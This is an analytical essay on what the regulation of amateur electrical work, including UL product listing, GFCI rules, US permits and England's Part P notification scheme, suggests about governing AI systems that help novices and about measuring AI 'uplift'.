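# Governing AI help for amateurs: lessons from the rules on do-it-yourself electrical, gas and plumbing work

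## Why the rules for home wiring, gas and plumbing bear on AI

Adding a socket to a kitchen wall is one of the smaller jobs in domestic wiring. It involves switching off the right circuit, running a cable to the new position, fixing a box in the wall, connecting each conductor to its own terminal and tightening the screws. A badly wired socket often works at first. A loose connection may run warm for years before it chars anything, and a missing earth wire makes no difference until a fault makes an appliance's metal casing live.

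Gas and plumbing work can go wrong in the same delayed way, and many governments regulate all three trades even inside private homes. For a long time, regulators could also rely on the difficulty of the work. It kept most people from trying, because a householder who could not tell one wire from another called an electrician. It also made those who did try safer, because anyone who had learned to add a socket had usually learned what a badly installed one can do.

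Fear of electrical work was never a complete barrier to amateurs. In a YouGov survey for NICEIC, a British body that certifies electricians, 30% of UK adults said they had attempted electrical work at home, although 89% agreed that some of it could be dangerous or life-threatening, according to Electrical Contracting News' *NICEIC highlights dangers of DIY electrical works*. NICEIC has an interest in that result, but the point holds even if the true share is somewhat lower.

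Artificial intelligence (AI) raises the same problem in many more fields. A chatbot can explain how to wire a socket, but it can also explain laboratory methods or help find flaws in software, where a mistake or a malicious user can do far more damage. In each case the person asking may be an amateur, or novice, meaning someone who does a task without the training or licence that its practitioners normally have. Regulators of wiring, gas and plumbing faced an earlier form of this problem when new products let householders do work that had needed a trained person, and they have a long record of responding to it.

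### Three ways a product can lower the skill a job needs

A product's design can make a task easier. The moulded plug on a washing machine, for example, removes the need to splice wires, and with it most of the danger of installation. Under the rules in *Electrical Work on Residential Property*, a guide from Washington State's Department of Labor & Industries, anyone may install an appliance that has a cord and plug. But only the owner or a licensed contractor may install a hard-wired appliance, which requires splicing wires inside a junction box.

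A product can also make errors less harmful without making the task any easier. In home wiring, the usual protective device cuts the current when it leaks to earth. It is called a residual current device (RCD) in Britain and a ground-fault circuit interrupter (GFCI) in the United States. It doesn't prevent someone from drilling into a hidden cable, but it stops the current sooner if they do. Education Authority Northern Ireland's *Electrical Safety* lists this among the common errors of home improvers and advises them to use an RCD.

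The remaining way is to supply the knowledge, as manuals did first and online videos did later. Tubefilter's *UK Study* (2014) describes a survey of more than 2,100 people by the charity Electrical Safety First, in which 39% said they would feel confident rewiring a small appliance from instructions they had found online. About 6% had damaged their homes after following such advice. Instructions can make readers more confident without making them more competent. They also don't remove the hazard, because the cable is just as live and the reader may skip a step or have wiring that the writer didn't anticipate.

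An AI system mainly supplies knowledge. In one case in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of AI failures, a customer asked the chatbot of the Australian hardware chain Bunnings how to replace the plug on an extension cord and received six steps. The customer was in Queensland, where only a licensed electrician may legally do that work. A video would have given the same information, but a chatbot answers the customer's own question and will take a follow-up question if the wires are not the expected colour.

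AI can also make some tasks easier. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of biological risks, describes "agentic scaffolding", software around an AI model that lets it plan, call other tools and act on their outputs. Where the whole task happens on a computer, such a system does part of the work itself, much as the plug removes the need for a splice. An amateur wiring a kitchen still has to do the physical work. AI does not inherently make errors less harmful. It may give a warning or identify a mistake in a photograph of the wiring, but the amateur has to ask and then heed the answer, whereas an RCD trips whether or not anyone is paying attention.

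### Uplift

Researchers call the gain from such help *uplift*, meaning how much more a person can do with an AI system than with other available means, such as an internet search. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), RAND, an American research institute, uses the term for any gain in human performance, while the UK AI Safety Institute focuses more narrowly on what bad actors could do with AI. The paper also objects to the word itself because it presupposes an improvement, when AI help can leave a person's performance unchanged or make it worse.

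*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes a single number for harmful uplift, and the arithmetic works for any task:

U = (performance of the person with AI) ÷ (performance of the person alone)

A value of 1 means that the AI made no difference, and a value of 5 means that it multiplied performance by five. The value depends on what help a novice working "alone" is allowed. Suppose a novice makes two sound electrical joints out of ten with no help, four after an internet search, and six with a chatbot. The ratio is 3 when the chatbot is compared with no help, but only 1.5 when it is compared with the search. Zhang, Knight and colleagues, in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, compare novices who have AI with novices who have only the internet. Internet access is the better baseline for policy, since an amateur who loses the chatbot can still use a search engine.

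The ratio also doesn't show the starting level. A novice who goes from one sound joint in a hundred to three also scores 3, though the other ninety-seven are still bad. Someone also has to decide what counts as performance. If the measure is whether the new socket works, a chatbot could show large uplift while the number of dangerous sockets went up.

### Five places to apply a rule

A control point is a place where a rule can be applied. Five matter for home trades: the product, the person, the job, the supply of energy or materials, and the aftermath of harm. Washington State's electrical law uses all five, and Washington State L&I's *Electricians and Electrical Installations* (2024) reproduces the law in full.

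The rules there control the *product* by banning the sale of electrical equipment for a hot tub or swimming pool unless it bears the certification mark of an approved testing laboratory. They control the *person* by requiring training. A specialist in residential wiring normally needs 4,000 hours of supervised work before taking the examination, and a general, "journey level" electrician needs an apprenticeship of 8,000 hours. They control the *job* by requiring somebody to buy a permit for each piece of work at a particular address. They control the *supply* at the point of connection and afterwards. Whoever makes a new installation must normally get an inspector's approval before asking the electricity company to connect it, and an inspector may cut off wiring that is dangerous and breaks the rules. In the *aftermath*, a person whose defective work injures someone or damages property remains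 liable for it, and the state accepts no liability for having inspected and approved that work.

These controls reach different people. A rule about products affects even a householder who has never heard of the electrical code. Permits depend on people applying for them. Control of supply can reach someone who never applied for a permit, but only if the job needs a new connection, and a kitchen socket usually doesn't because the house already has power.

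### How the rules fit together on one socket

The technical rules come from an installation code, a set of requirements for how work must be done that becomes binding once a government adopts it. The American one, the National Electrical Code, dates from the late 1800s, and the National Fire Protection Association has sponsored it since 1911. *Standing the Test of Time* (Johnston, 2023) stresses that the code contains minimum requirements and was never meant as an instruction manual for untrained people. Washington State applies the 2023 edition and plans to replace it with the 2026 edition on 31 December 2026 (Washington State L&I, *Electrical Laws & Rules*).

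Johnston, a retired standards director of the electrical contractors' association, says the North American safety system consists of installation codes, product safety standards and enforcement. Accredited laboratories test listed products against published product safety standards and continue to check them in production. A householder who buys a listed socket, box and cable therefore does not have to judge whether the plastic will resist heat.

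Enforcement begins with who does the work. A licence is official permission to practise a trade, which the holder earns through training and an examination. In Washington, an owner who hires someone for electrical work must hire a licensed contractor, who uses certified electricians and buys the permit. The owner may instead do the work under a homeowner exemption, which lets people do specified work on their own home without a trade licence. The exemption does not cover wiring in a new building intended for rent or sale (with a narrow exception for an owner who will live in one unit of a building with up to four), or in a property that the owner puts up for sale within 12 months of acquiring it. A friend or neighbour may help, as long as nobody involved claims to be in the business.

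The exemption for homeowners removes only the licence requirement. In Oregon, *ORS 479.540*, as published by Public.Law, still requires the owner's work to comply with the state's building and electrical requirements. Similarly, in Wisconsin, the City of New Berlin's *Contractors & Homeowner Privilege* requires owners who do their own electrical or plumbing work to live in the house, do the work themselves, follow the code and get an inspector's approval.

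An amateur electrician in Washington State generally needs a permit, which is official permission for one job and is usually followed by an inspection. How closely the state checks the work depends on the job. Replacing up to five worn sockets like for like needs no permit. A short extension of one ordinary circuit counts as minor work, which the state may inspect at random, if it feeds no more than two outlets and leaves no wiring that an inspector would need to see before it is covered. A new cable inside an open kitchen wall goes through the full procedure, and the owner must request an inspection before covering it.

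The City of Portland, across the border in Oregon, also requires a permit for a new outlet, and its instructions describe what the inspector looks for. At the "rough-in" inspection, the boxes are in the wall, the cables run between them, the grounding conductors are joined, and metal plates protect the cable from nails where needed. The insulation and outlets are not yet installed, so all of this work is visible. If it fails, the inspector lists the corrections. At the final inspection, the cover plates are on and the power is live. An inspection between these two covers changes to the main panel or the incoming supply, but adding one outlet seldom involves such changes.

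Owners have their work inspected instead of having to prove their own skill. The system therefore relies on the skill of the inspector, who in Washington needs four years as a journey-level electrician or an equivalent mix of schooling and practice. Some cities also consider the owner's skill. Under the City of Boise's *Residential Electrical (424)*, officials may void a homeowner's permit if it becomes clear that the person does not know enough to finish, and the owner must then hire a contractor and pay for a new permit. The Town of Carlisle's *Homeowners Electrical Permit Guidelines* call for a letter, before the work starts, in which the home insurer confirms that it knows about the work and covers the owner for problems arising from it.

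In England, by contrast, certain building work is *notifiable*, which means that someone must report it to a building control body, or a registered person must do or certify it.

### Harm to the amateur, accidents to others, and harm on purpose

An amateur who adds a socket may get a shock, and a government might reasonably leave some of that risk to the amateur's own judgement. The risk of fire is harder to leave to the amateur, because a fire can also harm the family, the neighbours, and perhaps a later owner who doesn't know that anyone touched the wiring. Fires involving an electrical failure or malfunction killed 418 civilians in American homes in 2011, according to National Fire Protection Association figures in the Washington guide. The count includes electrical failures of every kind, so it doesn't show how many of these deaths involved amateur work.

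Trade rules were built for those two kinds of harm. The same guide gives public safety, fire safety and consumer protection as the principles behind state inspections. It warns owners who skip the permit that they may face fines, lose their electricity, or have trouble selling or insuring the house. Those risks give an owner who plans to stay in the house good reason to comply, but they wouldn't deter someone who wanted to cause a fire. Product law does cover foreseeable misuse, which is wrong use that a maker should expect and may have to design or warn against, but the typical case is someone overloading an extension cord through carelessness rather than malice.

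AI policy has to cover deliberate harm to others as well as the kinds of harm that the rules for home wiring, gas and plumbing address. In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 experts about 16 studies of AI's effect on human performance. Seven of those studies aimed, at least in part, to assess whether AI could help an attacker in a worst case. Learning to fit sockets would be of little use to an arsonist, but a person planning a biological attack may lack the very knowledge that an AI system could supply, and may phrase the request just as a student would.

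Some of the controls AI developers use resemble those in the trades. Tiered access gives users different AI capabilities depending on who they are and what they have shown about their purpose, which is roughly what a licence does. But it cannot restrict an open-weight model, because anyone can download the model's parameters and run it outside the developer's control. Whether a rule from the trades would work for AI therefore depends on why it worked there, and especially on how much it relied on amateurs wanting to avoid harm. Which controls worked once lack of skill no longer stopped amateurs, and do the reasons they worked apply to AI?

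## Certified products in American electrical work

Fire insurers, who had to pay when bad wiring burned down a building, were the first to control electrical products in the United States.

### Insurers, a laboratory and a code

In 1892 the companies insuring the World's Columbian Exposition in Chicago considered refusing to cover the fairground, where builders had run miles of untried wiring through buildings faced with jute and plaster. The insurers sent for William Henry Merrill, a young electrical inspector from Boston, and wrote the policies partly because of his inspections. According to *Engineering Progress* (2016), the authorised history of Underwriters Laboratories, Merrill had already urged the Boston insurers to test electrical equipment before it went on sale. They declined, but the Chicago insurers were willing to pay for the testing.

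According to UL Research Institutes' *Our History*, Merrill set up the Underwriters' Electrical Bureau above a fire patrol station, with $350 of equipment and money from two regional insurers' organisations. The bureau issued its first report in March 1894, on an asbestos paper described as fireproof, non-absorbent insulation. Merrill agreed that the paper was fireproof but found that it was absorbent and did not insulate. The next year the bureau completed 75 tests on a budget of $3,000, and in 1901 it became Underwriters Laboratories, or UL.

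Product testing alone could not make wiring safe, because an installer can connect a good switch badly. Installation rules existed, but there were too many, with more than five national standards in circulation by the end of the nineteenth century, according to a history by PASS National. In 1896 several national organisations formed a joint conference and sent a common draft to more than 1,200 interested parties in the United States and Europe. Their comments shaped the National Electrical Code of 1897, which the insurers' national board adopted in place of its own rules.

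The laboratory and the code depended on each other, because the code set out how to connect a switch and the laboratory established whether the switch was fit to connect. Insurers received UL's favourable reports and could consider them when deciding what to cover. In 1914 the insurers' board, UL and the National Fire Protection Association (NFPA) put the arrangement in writing. All three would help prepare installation rules, but only UL would judge whether a device was suitable.

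More organisations share the work today. A nonprofit, UL Standards & Engagement, writes many of the product standards. UL Solutions, a separate company, and competing laboratories test products against them. NFPA's panels draft the installation code, and its members can vote to strike out new wording at an annual meeting. Anyone unhappy with the result can appeal to NFPA's Standards Council. States and cities can amend the code when they adopt it. In September 2025, for example, a Minnesota state committee that included an electrician, an engineer and an inspector met to review the 2026 edition (Minnesota Department of Labor and Industry, 2025). Local inspectors then enforce the version their government has adopted.

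### From a standard to a mark

Listing starts with a published standard that sets out the tests for one type of product and what counts as passing. A new type of product may have no suitable standard, which was a problem for plug-in solar panels.

To have a device tested, the maker applies and describes it, and the laboratory decides how many samples it needs and in what sizes. In 1916 a test took between ten days and six months. Engineers try to find the point at which a sample fails by exposing it to harsher conditions than it should normally meet. UL's early staff tested some products by explosion or corrosion, and heated safes before dropping them.

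Standards also have to allow for foreseeable misuse. People whose smoke alarm goes off whenever they cook may take the battery out, which leaves them without a warning if there is a fire. Since 2022 the standard has required alarms to distinguish cooking from a house fire, according to UL Standards & Engagement. Since 1991 the organization's standard for garage-door openers has required two forms of protection against trapping someone. In both cases manufacturers had to change the product because a warning in the manual would not have been enough.

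If the samples pass, the maker may put the laboratory's mark on the product. In UL's early procedure, a council of outside experts with no business interest in the outcome had to approve the findings first. UL introduced its label service in 1906, and by 1923 it was issuing 50 million labels a month.

A passing sample doesn't guarantee that the factory will keep making the same product. The maker could switch to a cheaper plastic after the test, for example. UL therefore gave its inspectors a handbook for each product, had them check the first batch against it, and sent them back to the factory regularly. It also retested appliances at least once a year.

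The laboratory's final sanction is to withdraw the maker's right to use the mark. That keeps the mark off new goods but doesn't remove products already installed in people's walls. Getting those repaired or replaced is a job for the maker or the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), the federal agency responsible for dangerous household goods.

### Why a certificate covers only a stated use

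Section 110.3(B) of the National Electrical Code requires installers to follow the instructions that come with a product's listing. The laboratory that listed the product tested it for a particular use, and the results may not hold for other uses.

An electric-vehicle charger that passed every test can still overload the wiring if the installer ignores its current setting, leaving only the circuit breaker to protect the cable. NFPA's draft of the 2026 code describes a charger that can supply 80 amperes but that the installer has set to 40 to suit a 50-ampere circuit. The circuit must be rated for at least 125% of the charger's current, so the 40-ampere setting requires a 50-ampere circuit, and the full 80 amperes would require a 100-ampere circuit.

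The listing also has to match the job. A listing for charging a car doesn't cover sending power from the car back into the house. The draft treats that as a separate purpose. Testing a socket for a stated use is easier than testing a general-purpose AI model for one would be.

A certificate also covers only the hazards in the standard. UL and other fire experts helped make asbestos popular in homes and schools because it resisted fire, but it later proved deadly to people who inhaled it.

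### The ground-fault circuit interrupter

A GFCI detects a leak by comparing two currents. In a healthy circuit, all the current that goes out along one conductor comes back along the other. Both conductors pass through a magnetic ring inside the device, where the equal and opposite currents cancel. If someone standing on wet ground touches a live part, some of the current returns through the person and the earth instead. The currents in the ring no longer cancel, and the difference triggers a switch that cuts the power.

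An American GFCI for personal protection trips at a difference of about 5 milliamperes, or 0.005 amperes. (British RCDs for the same purpose usually trip at up to 30.) An ordinary 15-ampere circuit breaker allows 3,000 times that current, because its job is to stop the cable from overheating. UL 943, the product standard for GFCIs, sets a longer time limit for small leaks than for large ones. For a leak of I milliamperes, the limit in seconds is:

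t = (20 ÷ I)^1.43

A GFCI must cut the power within about 5.6 seconds at 6 milliamperes, one second at 20 and a tenth of a second at 100. In practice it can do so within milliseconds, according to CPSC's *Easily Installed Device Protects Family Against Electrocution*.

A GFCI cannot detect some dangers because they create no difference in current for it to measure. A person who touches both conductors while insulated from the ground gets a shock without current leaking to ground. A loose connection can also char a socket without tripping the GFCI.

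The code first required GFCIs in places where people were most likely to be wet or standing on the ground. It covered outdoor sockets in 1971, according to ESFI's *Ground-Fault Circuit Interrupters (GFCI)*, and bathrooms in 1975. By 1986 it also covered garages in new homes, but CPSC's *May Is Electrical Safety Month* still only recommended protection for kitchen counters and basement sockets. The code later added kitchens and crawl spaces, then laundry areas and dishwashers, and in 2020 sump pumps and outdoor equipment wired without a plug. Since these rules mainly govern new work, an older house can go without the protection for decades.

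Electrocutions have fallen a long way since the 1970s. In the table below, the earlier averages come from ESFI's *Ground Fault Circuit Interrupters* and the later ones from NEMA (2022), the trade association of electrical manufacturers. NEMA labels its figures 2011 to 2022, but 2011 to 2020 is more likely to be right, because NEMA's article appeared in May 2022 and ESFI's *Download the GFCI Code Book* gives the same total for 2011 to 2020. The last column is the difference between the other two.

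| Average deaths a year in the US | All electrocutions | Involving consumer products | All others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1971–1980 | 1,101 | 491 | 610 |
| 2011–2020 (probable period) | 246 | 41 | 205 |
| Change | −78% | −92% | −66% |

The US population grew by about half between the two periods, so the risk per person fell even more. CPSC's own figures also show a decline in consumer-product electrocutions, from 270 in 1990 to 180 in 2001. CPSC's *Ground-Fault Circuit-Interrupters (GFCIs)* (2008) says the devices "contributed significantly" to the decline but doesn't estimate how much of it they caused.

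We can make a rough guess from the last column of the table. Deaths that did not involve consumer products fell by two-thirds, and GFCIs in homes can explain little of that. If consumer-product deaths had fallen at the same rate, there would have been about 165 a year in the later period, not 41. The difference of 124 deaths a year reflects improvements specific to household products. GFCIs probably account for much of it, but double-insulated tools and better appliances may have helped too. The comparison could also understate the effect of GFCIs, because building sites use them too and some homes already had them in the 1970s. GFCIs very likely save many lives each year, but we can't work out a precise number from these figures.

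The benefit has to be weighed against nuisance trips, when a GFCI cuts the power although nobody is in danger. Air-conditioning contractors appealed against parts of the 2026 code for this reason, but the Standards Council turned them down, according to their trade association, ACCA (2025). Makers of vehicle chargers objected to a new GFCI requirement for hard-wired chargers because the product standard already required equivalent protection inside the charger. The council removed that requirement, according to Willie Snyder, an electrical foreman who posted part of the ruling on an electricians' forum.

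### A connector that only trained electricians can buy

Anyone can buy GFCIs and listed sockets. But the maker of one product for repairing aluminium wiring decided that certification was not enough and restricted who could obtain the product.

A copper shortage in the mid-1960s led American builders to use aluminium wire for ordinary household circuits. Aluminium connections can deteriorate, which raises their resistance and makes them overheat when current flows. A survey for CPSC found that aluminium-wired homes built before 1972 were 55 times as likely as copper-wired homes to have at least one outlet connection that had reached "fire hazard conditions", which meant sparks, charring or a cover-plate screw at 149°C. CPSC estimated that up to two million homes were affected, and it sued 26 manufacturers.

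Rewiring the house in copper solves the problem but is often too expensive. CPSC's *Repairing Aluminum Wiring* (2011) recommends a connector called COPALUM as an alternative. An electrician joins a short piece of copper wire to each aluminium end with a metal sleeve, using a power tool that squeezes the joint with about 10,000 pounds of force and in effect cold-welds the wires. For the full benefit, the electrician has to treat every aluminium connection in the house, including those inside light fittings and appliances.

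The maker supplies the connectors and the tool only to electricians it has trained, according to CPSC's *May Is National Electrical Safety Month*. CPSC considers the training necessary because a careless joint may not be safe or permanent. Amateurs can't ignore this restriction as they might a licensing law, because the repair is impossible without the tool.

Restricting the repair also made it harder to get. InspectAPedia's *Aluminum Wiring Inspection* reports that some homeowners and electricians found COPALUM too expensive or could not find an installer, and used ordinary twist-on connectors instead. Many such connectors overheated severely in CPSC's tests. Owners who believed the danger had gone might then ignore later signs of trouble and be worse off than before. CPSC now accepts a screw-type connector, AlumiConn, where COPALUM is unavailable, but still says a qualified electrician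 should fit it.

Switches and sockets marked CO/ALR are meant for direct connection to aluminium wire, and they perform better than unmarked ones. But some failed in laboratory tests that simulated normal use with the kind of wire found in existing homes. CPSC considers them an incomplete repair at best.

### Who may install a vehicle charger

The 2026 code also restricts who may install one kind of listed product. LightNOW's *Top Lighting EV Charger Changes in the 2026 NEC* (2025) includes among the changes a new section 625.4, under which permanently installed vehicle-charging equipment "shall be installed by qualified persons".

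The panel responsible approved the rule in October 2024 by 17 votes to 2. Its official reason was that the rule would ensure only qualified people did the work, which merely restates the rule. The electrical contractors' trade association had proposed it, according to Bryce Nesbitt, who later led the attempt to remove it. He described the dispute in *What's everyone's thoughts on proposed 625.4?*, a thread on an electricians' forum.

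Supporters in that thread argued that being able to plug in a charger doesn't qualify someone to install one. The installer has to judge whether the house's supply can carry the extra load and, on some models, set the maximum current. Jeffrey Holmes, one of the panel's two opponents, wanted a broader rule covering everything except portable chargers, because other plug-in models can also have adjustable settings.

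The other opponent, Karl Reighard, who voted on behalf of the electricity companies' association, pointed out that owners may connect water heaters, dryers and stoves, which use the same voltage and similarly high currents, and that nobody had shown chargers to be more dangerous. Reighard also doubted that inspectors could enforce the rule, since people usually buy a charger after moving in, when the final building inspection is over.

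Twelve people, including representatives of the repair company iFixit and the consumer group U.S. PIRG, filed motions to delete the section, according to the motions report of NFPA (2025). NFPA combined the motions into one, which its members rejected in Las Vegas on 20 June 2025.

Nesbitt mainly argued that amateurs would still install chargers under a ban but would do so without permits, so no inspector would see the work. *U.S. Electric Code Will Soon Ban DIY EV Charger Installs?* (Yikes, 2025), a Building Code Forum repost of a *MotorTrend* article, describes a likely way around the rule. An owner can get a permit for a 240-volt socket, say that it is for a welder, and plug in a charger after the inspection. That may be less safe than wiring the charger in directly, because a socket adds connections that can fail, and cheap sockets can overheat.

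The rule's effect will depend on what local officials mean by "qualified". The code's definition requires relevant skills, knowledge and safety training, but doesn't mention a licence. *MotorTrend* expected many states to require a licensed electrician anyway. Participants in the thread that Yikes started thought officials would continue their existing practice, which in Connecticut lets homeowners do their own electrical work. The code has required qualified installers for solar panels since at least 2017, so the wording is not as new as Nesbitt suggested. Posting as brycenesbitt in *Appeal on ban for DIY permits for EV charger install or repair*, he called it the code's first exception to an owner's right to build and maintain a house.

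The opponents have the better case on owner-occupied homes. The panel cited no accident figures, and a permit gives an inspector the chance to catch an incorrect current setting or an overloaded supply. However, it is unknown how many owners would go ahead without a permit, and the rule may do more good in apartment blocks and businesses.

### False marks, unlisted goods and who pays for the tests

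All of this depends on the mark being genuine. UL began using holographic labels to make its mark harder to copy, and three years later it started an anti-counterfeiting programme with US Customs. The programme led to the seizure of about 1.8 million products with false UL marks, including extension cords, fans and strings of lights. Their retail value was just over $15 million, or roughly $8 each, so the fakes were mostly cheap goods that few buyers would examine closely.

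A hologram also does little to help someone buying from a photograph on a website. Online sales make it easier to buy products that were never genuinely certified, and an electrical inspector is unlikely to see an extension cord or battery charger that arrives by mail. The federal workplace-safety agency requires employers to use certified electrical equipment, but that rule doesn't apply in private homes. Some governments have therefore put the duty on sellers. In response to battery fires, New York City has since 2023 required electric bicycles and scooters sold, rented or leased there to be certified to UL standards.

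The testers' independence is harder to guarantee. While insurers funded UL's work, they had a direct interest in strict tests because they paid for fire damage. UL separated its finances from the insurers' board in 1917 and relied on fees from manufacturers. A laboratory that depends on manufacturers' fees has a reason to please them, especially if they can take their next product to a competitor.

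UL charged companies for testing whether their products passed or failed, and about half failed in 1916. It also refused to consult for makers whose products had failed. These details come from UL's own history, but they describe real safeguards. The federal government adds another by requiring the laboratories it recognises for workplace equipment to be independent of the companies whose products they test, although those companies may pay for the testing.

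Outsiders can also check the results. CPSC did this by sponsoring tests of connectors for aluminium wire. Its staff then raised concerns about twist-on connectors with UL and a manufacturer, Ideal Industries, and CPSC attached both replies to the public record of a meeting on the subject. The staff decided to wait for further tests before proposing any change to the advice for householders.

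## England's rule on notifying home electrical work

A certified socket can still be badly wired, but England's Building Regulations did not cover home wiring until 2005. In 2004 faulty wiring to a cooker hood electrocuted Mary Wherry in her kitchen. The kitchen had been fitted four years earlier, and nobody had noticed the fault. Her mother, the politician Jenny Tonge, described the accident in a House of Lords debate reported in Hansard's *Building Regulations &c. (Amendment) Regulations 2012* (2013). Tonge had asked the government what it was doing about such work, learned that officials were already drafting a rule, and joined the campaign for it.

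### What Part P requires

The rule, Part P of the Building Regulations, came into force on 1 January 2005. It requires anyone who designs or installs wiring in a home to make "reasonable provision" against fire and injury. The usual way to do so is to follow BS 7671, the national wiring standard, according to *Building Regulations Part P, Electrical Safety in Dwellings* (2012), the Department for Communities and Local Government's assessment of the rule's costs and benefits.

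That duty covers every electrical job, down to replacing a socket, but only the riskier jobs are notifiable. At first these included a full rewire, a new circuit for a shower or cooker, a replacement consumer unit (the fuse box), and alterations in kitchens, bathrooms and gardens. Adding a socket to an existing living-room circuit was not notifiable.

Householders in England need no exemption to do their own wiring, because England does not license electricians as Washington State does. In Hansard (2004), Lord Rooker confirmed for the government that householders could continue to do this work, but said they would have to tell the local council about anything beyond minor work. The council would then be responsible for inspecting and testing it.

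### Three ways to get a job approved

Most notifiable work goes through a registered electrician. The electrician's firm joins a competent person scheme, run by a private body that the government has authorised to assess firms and inspect samples of their work. The firm can then certify its own work. It reports each job to the scheme, which sends a certificate to the householder and a notice to the council. About 13,000 firms belonged to the main trade bodies before Part P, and nearly 40,000 had registered by 2012.

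However, registration applies to the firm, and the person doing the work may have no qualifications. The House of Commons Communities and Local Government Committee asked a senior official whether an untrained person could rewire a house for a registered firm, and the official replied, "Well, it depends—yes" (*Building Regulations certification of domestic electrical work*, 2014). A qualified supervisor has to sign off the work, but the committee wanted everyone doing notifiable work to hold a trade qualification. Ministers refused in the department's *Government response to the CLG Select Committee's report* (2014). They pointed out that over 70% of registered firms have only one or two people, so the supervisor probably does the wiring too. That is a reasonable answer for small firms, but in a large firm safety depends on how many jobs each supervisor has to check.

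An unregistered electrician or a householder can instead notify a building control body (the council or a private inspector) before starting work. Officials expected in 2004 that this would cost £50 to £100, but by 2012 the average charge was £246. One reason, according to *Analysis of domestic fires of electrical origin in UK* (MAPJ1, 2012), was that councils had not trained their own inspectors in electrical testing and were paying outside electricians to do it. MAPJ1 is the pseudonym of a consultant engineer who opposed Part P from the start, but a later survey of council building control teams supports the point, since 75% brought in electrical expertise when needed.

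The newest option is third-party certification, in which a registered electrician inspects, tests and certifies someone else's work. The government announced this with its 2013 reforms, but it became available only in April 2014, under regulations described in the department's *Explanatory Memorandum* (2014). The department expected it to cost about £150, saving a householder roughly £100.

The lower price came with a less thorough check. The department had assumed two visits, one while the cables were still exposed, but found that £150 would pay for only one, so it planned for an inspection of the finished installation. MAPJ1 gives examples of faults that testing can miss at that stage. A nail may touch a live conductor inside a dry wall without affecting the insulation test, and an earth connection may pass a test at low current but break under the full current of a fault. Inspectors in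 Portland avoid some of these problems by looking at the cables before anyone closes the wall.

Third-party certification also depends on electricians being willing to vouch for an amateur's work. According to PBC Today, two of the competent person schemes offered it and two other major ones declined to.

### £3.50 against £251

Notifying a job costs a registered installer about £3.50 (a £2.50 fee and £1 of time). For anyone else, it cost £251 in 2012, including £5 of time to fill in the form.

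The comparison exaggerates the gap a little because registered firms also paid an average of £381 a year to belong to a scheme. A firm doing n notifiable jobs a year saved money by registering if

381 + 3.50n < 251n

which is true for any firm with at least two such jobs. The average registered firm in England did about 31. Spreading the annual fee over those jobs adds about £12 to each, so the real cost was nearer £16 than £3.50. That is still only a fifteenth or so of what a householder paid.

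This gave electricians a strong reason to register and have their work checked. Householders had no equivalent option, because the schemes assess qualifications and experience, and few people would pay an annual fee to wire one shower. It was cheapest for them not to report the work.

The department estimated that amateurs did 950,000 electrical jobs a year. It assumed that only 5% of these, or 47,500, were notifiable, since people tend to attempt smaller jobs. At £251 each, the total cost would be £11.9 million a year. But amateurs bore that full cost only if they all obeyed the rule, and the 47,500 was an estimate rather than a count of notifications from householders.

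Ministers doubted that householders were reporting small jobs. Baroness Hanham, speaking for the government in the Lords, called the fees "a strong disincentive" to doing so. The Commons committee found little or no evidence that householders were facing charges of £240 for simple work. Both could be true if most people avoided the charge by not reporting the work.

### How many deaths did Part P prevent?

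The department's estimate for electric shocks starts with deaths in homes in England and Wales. These averaged 13.6 a year in 2001–2005 and 8.2 a year in 2006–2010, a fall of 5.4. Adjusting for England's share of the population reduces the fall to about 5.0. Adroit Economics, the department's consultants, then assumed that Part P was responsible for half of it:

Deaths prevented a year = 5.0 × share due to Part P = 5.0 × 0.5 = 2.5

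The 50% figure is a judgement, not a measurement. The table below shows how the result changes with different percentages, using the government's standard value of £1.67 million for each death prevented.

| Share of the fall due to Part P | Deaths prevented a year | Value a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | £0 |
| 25% | 1.25 | £2.1 million |
| 50% (the department's assumption) | 2.5 | £4.2 million |
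| 100% | 5.0 | £8.3 million |

The fall is probably real. The averages correspond to 68 deaths in the first five years and 41 in the next five, and chance alone would produce a difference that large only about one time in a hundred. Deaths from shock outside the home did not change between the two periods, so the cause was probably something specific to housing.

Housing was also changing in other ways. The share of homes with an RCD rose from 40% in 2001 to 62% in 2009, and RCDs prevent most fatal shocks. Part P may have caused some of that increase, because electricians who follow the wiring standard fit more RCDs. The department statistically analysed its longest series of deaths, but there were too few deaths a year to separate the effect of Part P from the long downward trend. Many homes had also had no electrical work since 2005, and bad work can take years to become dangerous.

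Preventing deaths from shock accounts for £4.4 million of the estimated £39.8 million benefit in the first year (the department rounded the deaths up to 2.6 for this sum). More than half of the benefit comes from preventing injuries. Between 1990 and 2002, fixed wiring caused an average of 593 recorded shock accidents a year and portable appliances caused 1,621. The department assumed that Part P would prevent 30% of the accidents from fixed wiring and 15% of those from appliances, or about 421 injuries a year, worth £21 million. The recorded accidents all happened before the rule existed, so they can't show whether it worked.

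The department put Part P's benefits at £425 million and its costs at £350 million over ten years, a net gain of £75 million. It then found a net loss of £75 million under less favourable assumptions, which credited Part P with a quarter of the fall in shock deaths and with preventing about a third fewer fires. Both sets of assumptions are plausible, so the calculation doesn't show whether the rule was worth its cost.

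There is better evidence that Part P changed the electrical trade. Sales of test instruments for this kind of work grew by 35% in 2004 and 55% in 2005. In a survey of nearly 4,000 registered installers, 53% thought standards had improved and 39% saw no change. Installers had an interest in defending a scheme they had paid to join, but the rise in registration and testing is hard to explain without Part P.

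The rule may have helped amateurs most by discouraging them from doing electrical work themselves, since someone who learns that a job is notifiable may hire an electrician instead. In the early 1990s, a third of the deaths from fixed wiring and appliances where investigators knew what the victim was doing happened during do-it-yourself electrical work. But the rule can only deter people who have heard of it, and the Commons committee put public awareness of Part P at 14%.

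### What happened to electrical fires

In 2004 officials also predicted that Part P would prevent 1,536 fires a year in England and Wales. MAPJ1 tested this prediction in the analysis mentioned above, which is on the forum of the Institution of Engineering and Technology (IET). The IET is the engineers' body that publishes BS 7671 with the standards institution BSI.

MAPJ1 fitted one straight line to the number of electrical fires in homes from 1993 to 2005, and another to the figures from 1993 to 2011. Fires fell by about 101 a year on the first line but only 61 a year on the second, so the improvement had slowed after Part P. MAPJ1 used fires caused by cooking and candles as a comparison, since Part P should not affect them, and both of those trends improved when the later years were added.

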